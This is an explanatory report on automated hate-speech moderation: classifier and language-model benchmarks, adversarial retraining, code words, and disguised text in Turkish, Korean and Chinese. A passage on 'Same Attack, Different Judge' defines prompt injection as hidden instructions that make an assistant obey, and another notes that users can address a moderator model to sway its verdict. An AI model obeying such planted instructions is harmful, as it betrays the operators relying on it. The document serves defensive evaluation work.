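The table compares two of their datasets. Half the examples in each are hateful. Civil Comments has longer comments, and its hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which the Twitch audit also used, has more implicit hate.

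| Service | Civil Comments: recall | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Social Bias Inference Corpus: recall | Social Bias Inference Corpus: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| Perspective API | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

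Every service caught less of the hate in the second dataset. Google had the highest recall on both, but it wrongly flagged at least half of the acceptable messages. Amazon did best overall. Perspective's result on Civil Comments probably overstates its performance, because Jigsaw published that dataset and may have trained Perspective on similar comments.

The researchers tested the effect of group names by replacing a dominant group's name with a minority's and changing nothing else in the sentence. Substituting "gay" raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24. The effect varied by group, and names for Latino people more often lowered the score. The researchers also hid words in misclassified messages to measure how much each contributed to the error. Group names were prominent among the words that caused false positives, while words such as "lucky" and "health" helped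 hateful messages go undetected. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

The scores did contain some information about meaning. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences at the audit's threshold and wrongly flagged about 1% of the acceptable ones. But given one hateful and one acceptable sentence at random, it would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, a measure called the AUC, compared with 50% for guessing. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences but wrongly flagged more acceptable ones. On the real posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Perspective's AUC was only 74%, so a similar improvement in detection would have produced more false positives than on ToxiGen.

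Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the datasets' labels. Two of the researchers reread a sample of 1,086 messages that were labeled hateful but that the services had missed. Depending on the service, they judged 7% to 12% of them not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%.

### Does training on disguised examples solve the problem?

If a classifier fails on disguised messages, developers can add such messages to its training data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained one copy of each on Jigsaw's collection of human-written comments and another on ToxiGen. Then they attacked all four classifiers with software that had full access to each model and replaced words until the classifier changed its decision.

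The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier. Those successes became the test set, so each original classifier scored about 0% on it by construction. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then retrained the classifiers on a mixture with one attacked example for every three ordinary ones:

| Classifier | Attacked texts, after retraining | Ordinary texts, before | Ordinary texts, after |
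|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 65.8% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 59.1% | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 45.3% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 58.9% | 86.2% | 86.5% |

On ToxiGen, retraining corrected the classifiers' labels for about half of the attacked texts without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. The classifiers still got the other half of the attacked texts wrong.

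Both retrained classifiers were less accurate on ordinary Jigsaw comments than a filter that flagged nothing, which would be right 92.1% of the time because only 7.9% of the comments were toxic. After retraining, RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of the comments, so even if it missed every toxic one, it must have flagged at least 9% of the acceptable ones.

The attack on the Jigsaw comments could make a classifier either miss a toxic comment or flag an acceptable one. Only 583 of the 7,400 starting comments were toxic, so at least 88% of the attack's successes against BERT were acceptable comments that the classifier was made to flag.

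Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried a method that slightly alters the model's internal numbers during training instead of adding attacked texts. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, and accuracy on attacked texts reached 35% to 69%. On Jigsaw, however, the gain was unstable. BERT's accuracy on attacked texts peaked at 43% and fell to 11% after one more round of training.

It is unknown which target groups benefited from retraining. The results by group are for a different remedy, which switches off two of the classifier's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. On ToxiGen, this helped most with attacked sentences about Native Americans, raising accuracy by 41 points for BERT and 43 for RoBERTa, and least with those about Chinese people and disabled people. On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy rose by about 50 points on comments about Black people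 and 100 on those about people with intellectual disabilities, but there were fewer than 30 of the latter.

Even the larger gains are doubtful on Jigsaw, because the classifiers rely heavily on these heads to detect abuse. When 90% of the test comments were toxic, switching the heads off lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text by 37 points. A classifier that flags fewer comments will do better on a test made up mainly of acceptable comments that an attack had caused it to flag.

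The experiment doesn't show how the classifiers handle misspellings, because the attack replaced words rather than altering letters. Researchers have altered letters when training models on disguised Korean. The experiment also tested the retrained classifiers only on texts made to fool the original ones, whereas an adaptive user would try to fool the retrained ones.

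## What does a language-model moderator understand that the others miss?

The clearest advantage of a language-model moderator is that it follows a written rule, which an operator can change without collecting new labels or retraining the model. Language models are also better than the toxicity classifiers described above at distinguishing insults from quoted insults. They can often work out what a code word means if given examples of its use. There is less evidence about how well they use the surrounding conversation. On a narrow task with enough labelled examples, a small classifier can match an older language model at a tiny fraction of the cost.

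### Quoted, condemned and reclaimed words

"You're an idiot" uses an insult, while "He called me an idiot yesterday" only mentions one. In the HateCheck results, even the language model that Wang and Song singled out for confusing the two, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, made this mistake far less often than Perspective API.

In a narrow setting, software much simpler than a language model can learn to distinguish using a slur from objecting to one. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested models that count words and short phrases on 144 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half the sentences used a misogynistic slur as an insult, and half objected to one. A placeholder replaced every slur, so the models had to rely on the other words. The best model correctly classified all 72 objections but missed 14 of the 72 insults. It could do this well because a few phrases, such as the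 Hindi for "don't say", marked the objections. People object to slurs in many other ways, and a word-counting model has to learn each one from examples.

Reclaimed slurs are harder for every kind of system. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it to demean. None of the systems agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation did about as well as the general-purpose models.

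The general-purpose models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But part of the problem is missing information. The annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but a short post often gives no sign of who wrote it, and even a better model can't recover a fact missing from its input. The comparison is also rough for some of the moderation systems. Chance and Chang counted any flag from Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, as a verdict that the slur was derogatory, although it might have flagged the post for sexual content or something else.

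### Hate without hateful words

Large language models have plenty of the everyday knowledge needed to recognise the houseplant remark as an insult, and a platform can give them a written rule to look for such remarks.

It is harder to say how much this helps in practice. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the errors of commercial services by hand and found that the missed hate included implicit hate and hateful comments that looked like counterspeech. The language models in the Twitch audit caught far more hate than AutoMod, but that test mixed implicit and explicit hate, so it doesn't measure the gain on implicit hate alone.

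### Code words

Code words are harder to understand than sarcasm because outsiders don't share the knowledge they depend on. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white-supremacist Stormfront. For each forum, an expert labelled 3,050 candidate words, identifying 1,401 as in-group language on Incels and 399 on Stormfront. The models then had to pick out these words.

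Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, did best, with an F1 of 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. These scores are a poor guide to which forum is harder, because F1 depends on the share of candidates that are in-group words. Calling every candidate an in-group word would score about 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront, so Llama 3.3 improved on that baseline more at Stormfront. Incels users also build many of their words from a few recurring parts, which makes those words easy to spot. With those words excluded, the best F1 on Incels was 71.0.

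Spotting a code word is less useful than understanding it, so the researchers also asked Llama 3.3 for definitions and had experts check 2,400 of them. Given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. With ten posts, it defined only 73.5% of the Stormfront words correctly. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, and context rarely reveals what an acronym stands for. Examples can also mislead the model. For one term with a transphobic meaning, all ten posts supplied were about real helicopters.

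The increase from 44.7% to 90.3% came from what the researchers put in the prompt. An operator can do the same, but only for a word they already suspect, because they have to collect ten posts containing it. When the models had to pick out in-group words, adding example posts made them catch more of these words but also wrongly flag more ordinary ones. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the models treated a word's appearance on an extremist forum as evidence that it was an in-group word. They also point out that developers often remove toxic text from training data, which may make a model worse at interpreting the language it has to moderate.

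Finding code words that nobody has reported yet is much harder. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave software a collection of posts and some known dog whistles, which are expressions with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning for insiders. The software had to find the other dog whistles in the collection. The researchers' own system, EarShot, works in three steps:

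1. Convert every post to a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, find the most similar other post.
3. Ask a language model to list the dog whistles in the posts found, or filter those posts and extract their keywords.

The researchers scored each method by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. EarShot's best score was 23.3 on Reddit posts, all of which contained a dog whistle. Its best score was 5.7 on posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right, and 4.6 on seven million tweets. When Llama 3.1 8B listed dog whistles directly from the tweets, it found 60% of the known ones, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were on the researchers' list, so a human reviewer would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each listed term. Some of the other suggestions may have been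 real dog whistles missing from the list.

The language models in this test were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and today's largest models may do considerably better. But an operator who lets a classifier choose what a language model sees risks losing coded messages, whatever the model's size. The test exposed this problem in one version of EarShot, where a hate speech classifier chose which posts to search for keywords. On Gab, this version found mostly explicit slurs, while a much simpler method found subtler terms.

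### The surrounding conversation

A language model can take a whole conversation as input. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to classify full chats as well as single messages. In principle, such a model can rejoin a word that a user has split across two messages, or take into account that "nice teapot" came in the middle of a quarrel. A classifier can also take several messages at once, but it needs multi-message training examples.

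There is little evidence that reading earlier messages helps a moderator. The test in which Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations doesn't show how much the earlier messages contributed, and the two comparisons of filters described below used single messages or emails. A direct test would give the same model the same messages with and without the conversation. It would include ordinary quarrels and jokes among friends to see whether context prevents false positives. Each earlier message the model rereads also adds to the computing required.

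### A rule that an operator can rewrite

gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with each message, so an edit to the policy takes effect on the next message without retraining the model. OpenAI also publishes teen-safety policies for the model, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay, and developers can edit them.

A model needs suitable training to follow a policy instead of the patterns it has already learned. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes contradictory example training, in which the correct label for a message depends on the policy that comes with it. Suppose one message appears twice in the training data, labelled as violating under a strict policy and acceptable under a lenient one. A model that ignores the policy must give both copies the same score. The best such score is 0.5, which leaves an average penalty of log 2,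 or about 0.69. A model can bring the penalty close to zero only by using the policy. A conventional toxicity classifier is trained on only one set of labels, so it doesn't have to learn this.

The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of much larger models in seven areas of harm, including hate speech and harassment. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, which offers the model.

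*Would it stay up?*, an outside demonstration by Karg, applies CoPE to 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, dating from 2022 to 2026, and shows how the verdict on the same statement changes from one version of a rule to the next. The verdicts are CoPE's readings of the rules, not a record of what the platforms removed, and some are mistaken. Under three versions of Snapchat's short, broad rule, CoPE would remove a statement criticising immigration policy that was written to be acceptable. Its confidence in its mistakes on Snapchat's rules reached 79%. A moderator that follows written rules needs rules that explicitly distinguish attacking people from criticising a policy.

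Longer sets of rules are harder to apply correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify a message correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of messages and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the larger gpt-oss model without the safeguard training. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores suggest, because one wrong answer makes the whole message count as a failure. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each. With five policies, it would be about 86%.

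A written definition does not always change the verdict. Chance and Chang gave the systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Only the systems that take their policy in the prompt responded, and the definitions changed their explanations more than their verdicts. An operator who checks a new rule by reading the model's explanations could therefore think the rule is working when the verdicts have hardly changed. Comparing verdicts on a fixed set of labelled messages before and after the rule is added avoids this mistake.

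### Language models against purpose-built classifiers

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared five general-purpose language models with smaller models that Meta had trained for safety screening. It also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's written questions with probabilities instead of text.

One task was to detect injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a search result, so that the assistant obeys it. Another was to detect phishing emails. For each task, the researchers used 100 cases that a filter should catch and 100 that it should leave alone. These are the results without any attempt at evasion:

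| System | Injection: recall | Injection: false positive rate | Phishing: recall | Phishing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 | 98% | 0% | 77–81% | 0–1% |
| Jev | 97% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 30% | 9% | 52% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 64% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 11% | 4% | Not tested | Not tested |

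GPT-6 Astra caught 95% of the prompt injections, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 30%. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise categories of harmful content that don't include instructions hidden in a search result. The language models received a written question describing exactly what to look for. An older guard model can therefore miss most examples of a threat outside its categories, and a language model can detect such a threat from a description alone.

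This comparison does not show that language models beat trained classifiers in general. Llama Guard is normally used to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, but Li and colleagues didn't run it on their test of that task. On that test, the five language models caught 79% to 89% of harmful requests and wrongly stopped 9% to 17% of harmless ones, so a good classifier could compete with them. Prompt Guard 2 is a fairer comparison on injection because Meta trained it to detect injections. Its larger version still caught only 64%, even after the researchers lowered its threshold to suit the test. But that version has 86 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Llama Guard, so the test can't separate the effect of its design from that of its size.

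On phishing, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Llama Guard was only 12 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 phishing emails. But Llama Guard also flagged 10% of legitimate emails, while GPT-6 Astra flagged none. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the choice between the two designs, since all three GLM models caught more phishing than either GPT model. No single feature identifies a phishing email, so a filter has to weigh the sender, links and tone together. The best of these systems still missed about one in five phishing emails.

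### When a small classifier is the better choice

The strongest case for small classifiers comes from a test on chat from the game Dota 2. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, compared three kinds of filter:

- A simple classifier that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. It learned from Wikipedia comments.
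- DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which the researchers trained further on 2,613 Dota 2 messages.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they asked to label each message as toxic or clean.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and simple classifier | 80.8% | 93.8% | 61.2% | 0.035 seconds | $0.50 |
| DistilBERT | 94.3% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 0.1 seconds | $5 |
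| GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 62.8% | 84.4% | 0.7 seconds | $1,400 |
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 82.9% | 90.6% | 1.1 seconds | About $1,400 |

DistilBERT was slightly more accurate than GPT-4, eleven times as fast and 280 times cheaper. Training it took 49 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The difference in accuracy is uncertain because the researchers, to save money, tested the GPT models on only 100 messages. This gives GPT-4's 91% accuracy a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. DistilBERT was tested on 654 messages. The published rates imply that about 45% of those were toxic, compared with 32% of the GPT sample, so the precision figures aren't directly comparable. False positive rates are easier to compare, and work out to about 4% for DistilBERT and 9% for GPT-4.

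DistilBERT also had the advantage of being trained on chat from the same game, although the paper elsewhere describes that collection as reserved for testing. Its accuracy was 80% on a further "sample set", which the paper doesn't explain. Training on the same game didn't guarantee high accuracy, however. DialoGPT, which is five times the size of DistilBERT, was trained on the same number of Dota 2 messages and reached only 67.4%.

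Showing GPT-4 labelled Dota 2 messages did not close the gap. With five fixed examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 83%. With the five most similar messages from the collection, it caught one more toxic message than it had without examples, but wrongly flagged four more clean ones.

Both GPT models are now several generations old, and a current model would probably be more accurate. The experiment still shows that a small classifier trained on a few thousand labelled messages from one community can do very well on that community's ordinary chat. It did not test disguised messages or a change of rules, where the case for a language model is stronger.

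### Cost and delay

At the prices in the Dota 2 study, checking the 6.1 billion messages that Roblox users sent each day in early 2025 would cost about $8.5 million a day with GPT-4 and about $30,000 with DistilBERT.

Cheaper models that follow written instructions now exist, such as Jev, which costs $0.042 per million input tokens. With a 1,000-token policy and a 10-token chat message, a million checks would cost about $42, nearly all of it for processing the same policy repeatedly. This is far below $1,400 but several times the estimate for DistilBERT. A more detailed policy would also make every check more expensive. A classifier avoids this because its rule is built into the model.

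Delay matters most when a filter must act before a message appears. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the limit for live game chat at about 0.1 seconds, and Chakrabarti and colleagues use the same figure for real-time filtering. In Li and colleagues' test of harmful requests, the language models typically took between 4 and 24 seconds. Jev took 0.7 seconds but wrongly stopped 27% of harmless requests, more than any of the language models. CoPE takes less than 0.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, which is close to the limit but may not meet it.

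Platforms can avoid the delay by showing the message first and checking it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes does this with its internal reasoning model, which can still intervene if it finds a problem. Checking afterwards does little harm for a forum post that few people see in the first minute, but in a game chat the target of an insult will already have read it.

### Inconsistent verdicts

Unlike a keyword list, a language model can give different verdicts on the same message. Li and colleagues resent each message or email unchanged twice. On phishing, where only two answers were possible, the five language models changed their verdict in 1.5% to 5.2% of the repeats. On the test of harmful requests, which also allowed intermediate outcomes such as human review, they changed it in 4.8% to 8.6%. Two users who post the same sentence may therefore be treated differently, and a human moderator who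 investigates a complaint may be unable to reproduce the original decision. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce the problem but triple the cost.

Llama Guard 3 never changed its answer on phishing, so it missed the same emails each time. However, Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that trained classifiers of similar accuracy can disagree about individual messages because of arbitrary choices during training, such as the random starting point. Users may notice this when a platform updates its classifier.

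A language model's verdicts can also vary with the wording of the rule. According to earlier work cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, small changes in phrasing can alter them even when the meaning stays the same. Karg found that asking CoPE two questions at once shifted its answers, so Karg asked each one separately. Editing a policy is quick, but an operator who rewrites one sentence to fix a mistake has to retest the rest of the policy, as a developer would retest a classifier after retraining it.

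A language-model moderator receives the rule and the user's message in the same input, so users can try to influence the verdict by addressing the moderator in their messages.

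## What changes with suffix-rich languages and non-Latin scripts?

An English noun has few written forms, so an administrator who lists "house" can cover the others by adding "houses", "house's" and "houses'". Turkish can put into one word what English spreads over several. *Evlerimizde* means "in our houses" and consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-de* (in). Turkish, Korean, Finnish, Hungarian and Swahili are agglutinative languages, which build words by adding strings of suffixes or prefixes to a stem.

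A Turkish noun has 2 numbers, 7 possessive options (no owner, or one of six) and 6 cases, which makes 84 combinations. Some are spelled the same, so the 84 forms of *ev* (house) have only 58 different spellings. *Evleri*, for example, can mean "his houses", "their house", "their houses" or, as the object of a verb, "the houses". Derivation adds new words, such as *evli* (married) and *evsiz* (homeless), which take endings of their own.

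### Three ways to list a Turkish word

The most direct solution is to list every form. Software can generate the 58 spellings, but the list still misses any misspelling and any derived word that nobody thought to include. It also catches unrelated words that are spelled the same as one of the forms. For example, the forms of *koy* (bay) include *koyu* and *koyun*, which also mean "dark" and "sheep".

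Listing stems makes the list shorter. One entry for any word that starts with "ev" covers all 58 spellings, but it also catches the Turkish words *evren* (universe), *evrak* (documents) and *evet* (yes). Longer stems match fewer unrelated words, but some of them change before a suffix. *Kitap* (book) becomes *kitabım* (my book), so an entry for words starting with "kitap" misses the second form. Other agglutinative languages cause similar problems. In Finnish, *katu* (street) becomes *kadun* (of the street). In Swahili, the start of the word changes. *Kitabu* (book) becomes *vitabu* (books), so an entry for words starting with "kitabu" misses the plural.

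Biyik, Lee and Feldman (2024), in *Turkish Delights*, used stem patterns to collect Turkish euphemisms from large bodies of text. Their pattern for a phrase meaning "to end a pregnancy" stops one letter before the end of *hamilelik* (pregnancy), because the final "k" often turns into "ğ". It matched many forms that a list might lack, including one that means "I heard that she will end it". It also matched "she could not end it", which means the opposite. This did no harm because people then read the examples and judged how each phrase was used, a step missing from a keyword filter that blocks on a match.

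Morphological analysis is the most careful of these methods. The software has a dictionary of stems and a set of grammar rules, and works roughly like this:

1. Find every stem that could begin the word, allowing for changes such as "p" to "b".
2. Keep a stem only if the rest of the word is a valid string of suffixes.
3. If several analyses remain, choose one from the context.

This connects *kitabım* to *kitap* and leaves *evet* unchanged. The third step is harder because a word like *koyun* could mean "sheep", "of the bay", "your bay" or the command "put", and only the sentence it appears in shows which meaning applies. *Context Aware Lemmatization and Morphological Tagging Method in Turkish* (2025) therefore uses a word's meaning when analysing its form.

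Morphological analysis does little against evasion. If a user replaces a letter of the stem with a digit, the analysis fails because the altered stem is not in the dictionary. It also fails on new slang until somebody adds it to the dictionary.

A filter can also lose information by reducing each word to its stem. Turkish usually negates a verb with a suffix, so *döveceğim* (I will beat) and *dövmeyeceğim* (I will not beat) have the same stem, even though the first could be a threat and the second a promise. A filter that analyses Turkish words should keep the suffixes, at least the negative ones.

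### The two Turkish i's

In Turkish, dotted "i" (capital "İ") and dotless "ı" (capital "I") are separate letters, so lowercasing, the simplest step in normalisation, can cause matching errors. Under English rules "I" becomes "i", so SINIR (border) turns into *sinir* (nerve), and a list entry for one word matches the other. Unicode's default rule turns "İ" into an "i" followed by a separate dot character, so SİNİR may fail to match *sinir* even though it is the same word.

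Turkish lowercasing rules fix both errors but turn the English "IDIOT" into "ıdıot", which no longer matches "idiot". A service with users in both languages could first identify the language of each message, but this is unreliable for messages of two or three words. It could instead convert all four letters (I, ı, İ and i) to a plain "i", but then the Turkish words for "border" (sınır) and "nerve" (sinir) become identical.

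Many people type Turkish without its special letters, so a typed *sinir* may mean either "nerve" (*sinir*) or "border" (*sınır*). Software can try to restore the missing letters from context. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) included this step in its normalisation, which improved the classification of tweets as positive or negative.

### What the Turkish tests measure

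Few published tests show how much the choice between these methods matters for moderation. The clearest figure comes from search engines, where *Turkish Text Retrieval Experiments Using Lemur Toolkit* (2014) reports that reducing words to their stems improved results by up to 20%, and that a stemmer using Turkish grammar rules did best. A filter may gain less, because a wrong match blocks somebody's message, whereas a person searching can skip a wrong result. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms in Cyberbullying Detection* (2021) left stemming out, partly because cutting Turkish words to their roots changes their meaning, and gives no comparison with and without it.

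Toxicity classifiers and language models don't need a list of word forms. They split words into tokens, so *evlerimizde* and *evlerde* can share a token, and training on one word can help a model with the other. How well this works depends on how closely the token boundaries match the boundaries between stem and suffix.

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) studies sarcasm by testing trained classifiers and language models on 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site. On the entries without sarcasm, BERTurk, a version of BERT trained on Turkish, had an F1 of 83, while XLM-RoBERTa, which covers about a hundred languages, had 74 or 77, depending on which Turkish dataset the researchers trained it on. The study was not about suffixes, and the two models differ in other ways, but BERTurk's Turkish vocabulary may explain part of the gap.

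Sarcasm made far more difference than the choice of classifier. The trained classifiers caught 66% to 82% of the plainly hateful entries but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which were given a definition of hate speech in Turkish and no training examples, caught 82% and 76% of the sarcastic hate. But they also flagged much of the harmless sarcasm. Calculated from the published precision and recall, GPT-4.1's false positive rate was about 26% on plain entries and 55% on sarcastic ones, and Llama's was about 42% and 60%. Many of the mistakes were sarcastic remarks about politics. Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose discussion topics where hostility was likely, so these rates would be lower in ordinary traffic.

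A simple way to make a classifier tolerate suffixes is to train it on every run of three to five letters, so that it can recognise a stem whatever follows. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ArabicDialectSafety* on Arabic, which also attaches pronouns, prepositions and the word for "the" to other words. Their simple classifier used both whole words and letter fragments, and reached an F1 of 93 at separating safe from unsafe requests in standard Arabic and five dialects. A BERT model trained on Arabic tweets reached 95. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, given 14 examples each, scored 70 to 74.

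The test favoured the trained classifiers, because the same teams of writers produced the training and test requests. Every request about fraud, bullying or hate speech, which together made up a quarter of the collection, was unsafe, so a classifier could get these right by recognising the topic. Even so, the best model's F1 was 85 on Moroccan Arabic, compared with at least 95 on each of the other varieties.

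### Korean blocks and spaces

Korean also adds suffixes, and its alphabet, Hangul, makes them harder to separate from the stem. Hangul groups letters into one square block per syllable. The block 한 (han), for example, consists of ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n). With 19 possible first consonants, 21 vowels, and 27 final consonants or none, there are 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks, and Unicode gives each its own code. A plain keyword filter therefore treats two blocks that differ in one letter as unrelated characters. A suffix can also change a block in the stem. The verb stem 가 (go) becomes 간다 (goes), which no longer contains the block 가.

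Korean readers can understand a good deal of misspelled text. The words 낫 (sickle), 낮 (daytime) and 낯 (face) sound the same when spoken alone, so a reader who sees the wrong one in a sentence can sound it out and guess the right one. Software can detect some of this similarity by splitting syllable blocks into letters before comparing words. In 한국 (Korea), which has two blocks and six letters, one altered letter then changes a sixth of the word instead of half.

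Korean spacing is also flexible. Korean puts spaces between phrases, but people often omit them in casual writing, and readers can still understand the text. As in English, a filter that ignores spaces to catch split words can find false matches across word boundaries. For example, the well-known Korean sentence 아버지가 방에 들어가신다 means "Father goes into the room". Without spaces, it contains 가방 (bag), and moving one space changes the meaning to "Father goes into the bag".

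Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, measured how disguise affects trained classifiers. They first studied reviews on Google Maps and hotel booking sites that Korean customers had written in a disguised form, which other Koreans can understand but translation software handles poorly. From these they drew up 12 rules of five kinds: changing letters by sound, changing them by shape, borrowing from other scripts, moving syllables or spaces, and inserting symbols. To build their dataset, KOTOX, they took 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences and made three disguised versions of every pair. Each version combined two to four kinds of disguise.

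These are the F1 scores of a multilingual toxicity classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, before and after further training on the Korean sentences:

| Further training | Ordinary text | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28 | 56.80 |
| Ordinary text | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| Disguised text | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| Both | 96.16 | 88.13 |

The classifier trained on ordinary Korean scored an F1 of 95 on ordinary text but was nearly useless on disguised text. Half the test sentences are toxic, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 50. An operator who tested only ordinary messages would have no reason to suspect the problem. Training on disguised text raised the score on disguised text to almost 90, without the loss on ordinary comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga saw when they retrained classifiers on attacked English comments.

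The score of 89.57 applies only to the kinds of disguise used in training, because the same 12 rules produced both the training and test sentences. A user who invents a thirteenth rule could push the score back towards 54 or barely affect it, depending on how much the new rule resembles the old ones.

In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues trained three language models to turn disguised Korean back into ordinary Korean, then tested them on 144 real disguised reviews. They scored the output from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shared with the correct text. After training, the models scored 34 to 40 on sentences disguised by the rules and 22 to 31 on the real reviews. They had scored 6 to 16 on the real reviews before training, so some of what they learned carried over. This is limited evidence, because the reviews came from the same kind of site as the rules and nobody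 was trying to get past the trained models.

The disguises left the text readable to native speakers. Three of them averaged 82 on 500 of the rule-made sentences, compared with 53 for GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt.

HateBERT's error rate also varied with the kind of disguise. When trained on the disguised sentences, it misjudged 27% of those with altered sounds, 35% of those with moved syllables or spaces and 36% of those with inserted symbols. Because every sentence combines at least two kinds of disguise, these groups overlap, and the effect of any one kind can't be separated from the others.

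### Chinese without word boundaries

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a filter can't match whole words until software has divided the text into words. For example, 发展中国家 means "developing country", but its third and fourth characters spell 中国 (China), so a filter for 中国 will match the phrase if it hasn't been divided first. The software that divides text relies on a dictionary and common patterns, so a disguised word can make it misplace the boundaries of neighbouring words.

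Chinese writing also has many sound-alikes. Mandarin has about 400 syllables, ignoring tone, while everyday writing uses some 3,500 characters, so a typical syllable can be written with several different characters. A writer can replace a character with one that sounds the same or nearly the same, and a reader can recover the meaning by saying the sentence aloud.

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected PCR-ToxiCN, a set of 500 real comments with sound-alikes from RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Half are offensive. In the other half, people used sound-alikes for fun or typed the wrong character by accident. The best of the seven language models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 67.2. That is barely above the 66.7 a filter would get by flagging everything, but such a filter would also flag every harmless comment. O3-mini wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless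 comments and caught 54.4% of the offensive ones. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.4% and caught 43.6%.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. One comment literally reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", but its sounds suggest that an idiot has gone mad. GPT-4o missed the second meaning, and its explanation was that the sentence contained no sound-alikes and merely described a building. Asking the models to reason step by step generally made detection worse. GPT-4o's recall fell from 43.6% to 37.2%, and that of the largest Qwen2.5 model from 58.8% to 47.2%.

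Guo and colleagues improved detection by giving the models each comment's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, without tone marks. GPT-4o then caught 50% of the offensive comments instead of 43.6%, but wrongly flagged three more of the 250 harmless comments. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caught 58% instead of 52.4%, and wrongly flagged two more. Producing pinyin takes very little computing, but the models still missed about half of the offensive comments.

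Many Chinese characters consist of simpler characters, so writers can also disguise them by splitting them up. For example, 好 (good) consists of 女 (woman) and 子 (child). A writer can replace it with 女子, and a reader may mentally rejoin the parts. A filter can't safely rejoin them everywhere, because 女子 is also an ordinary word for "woman".

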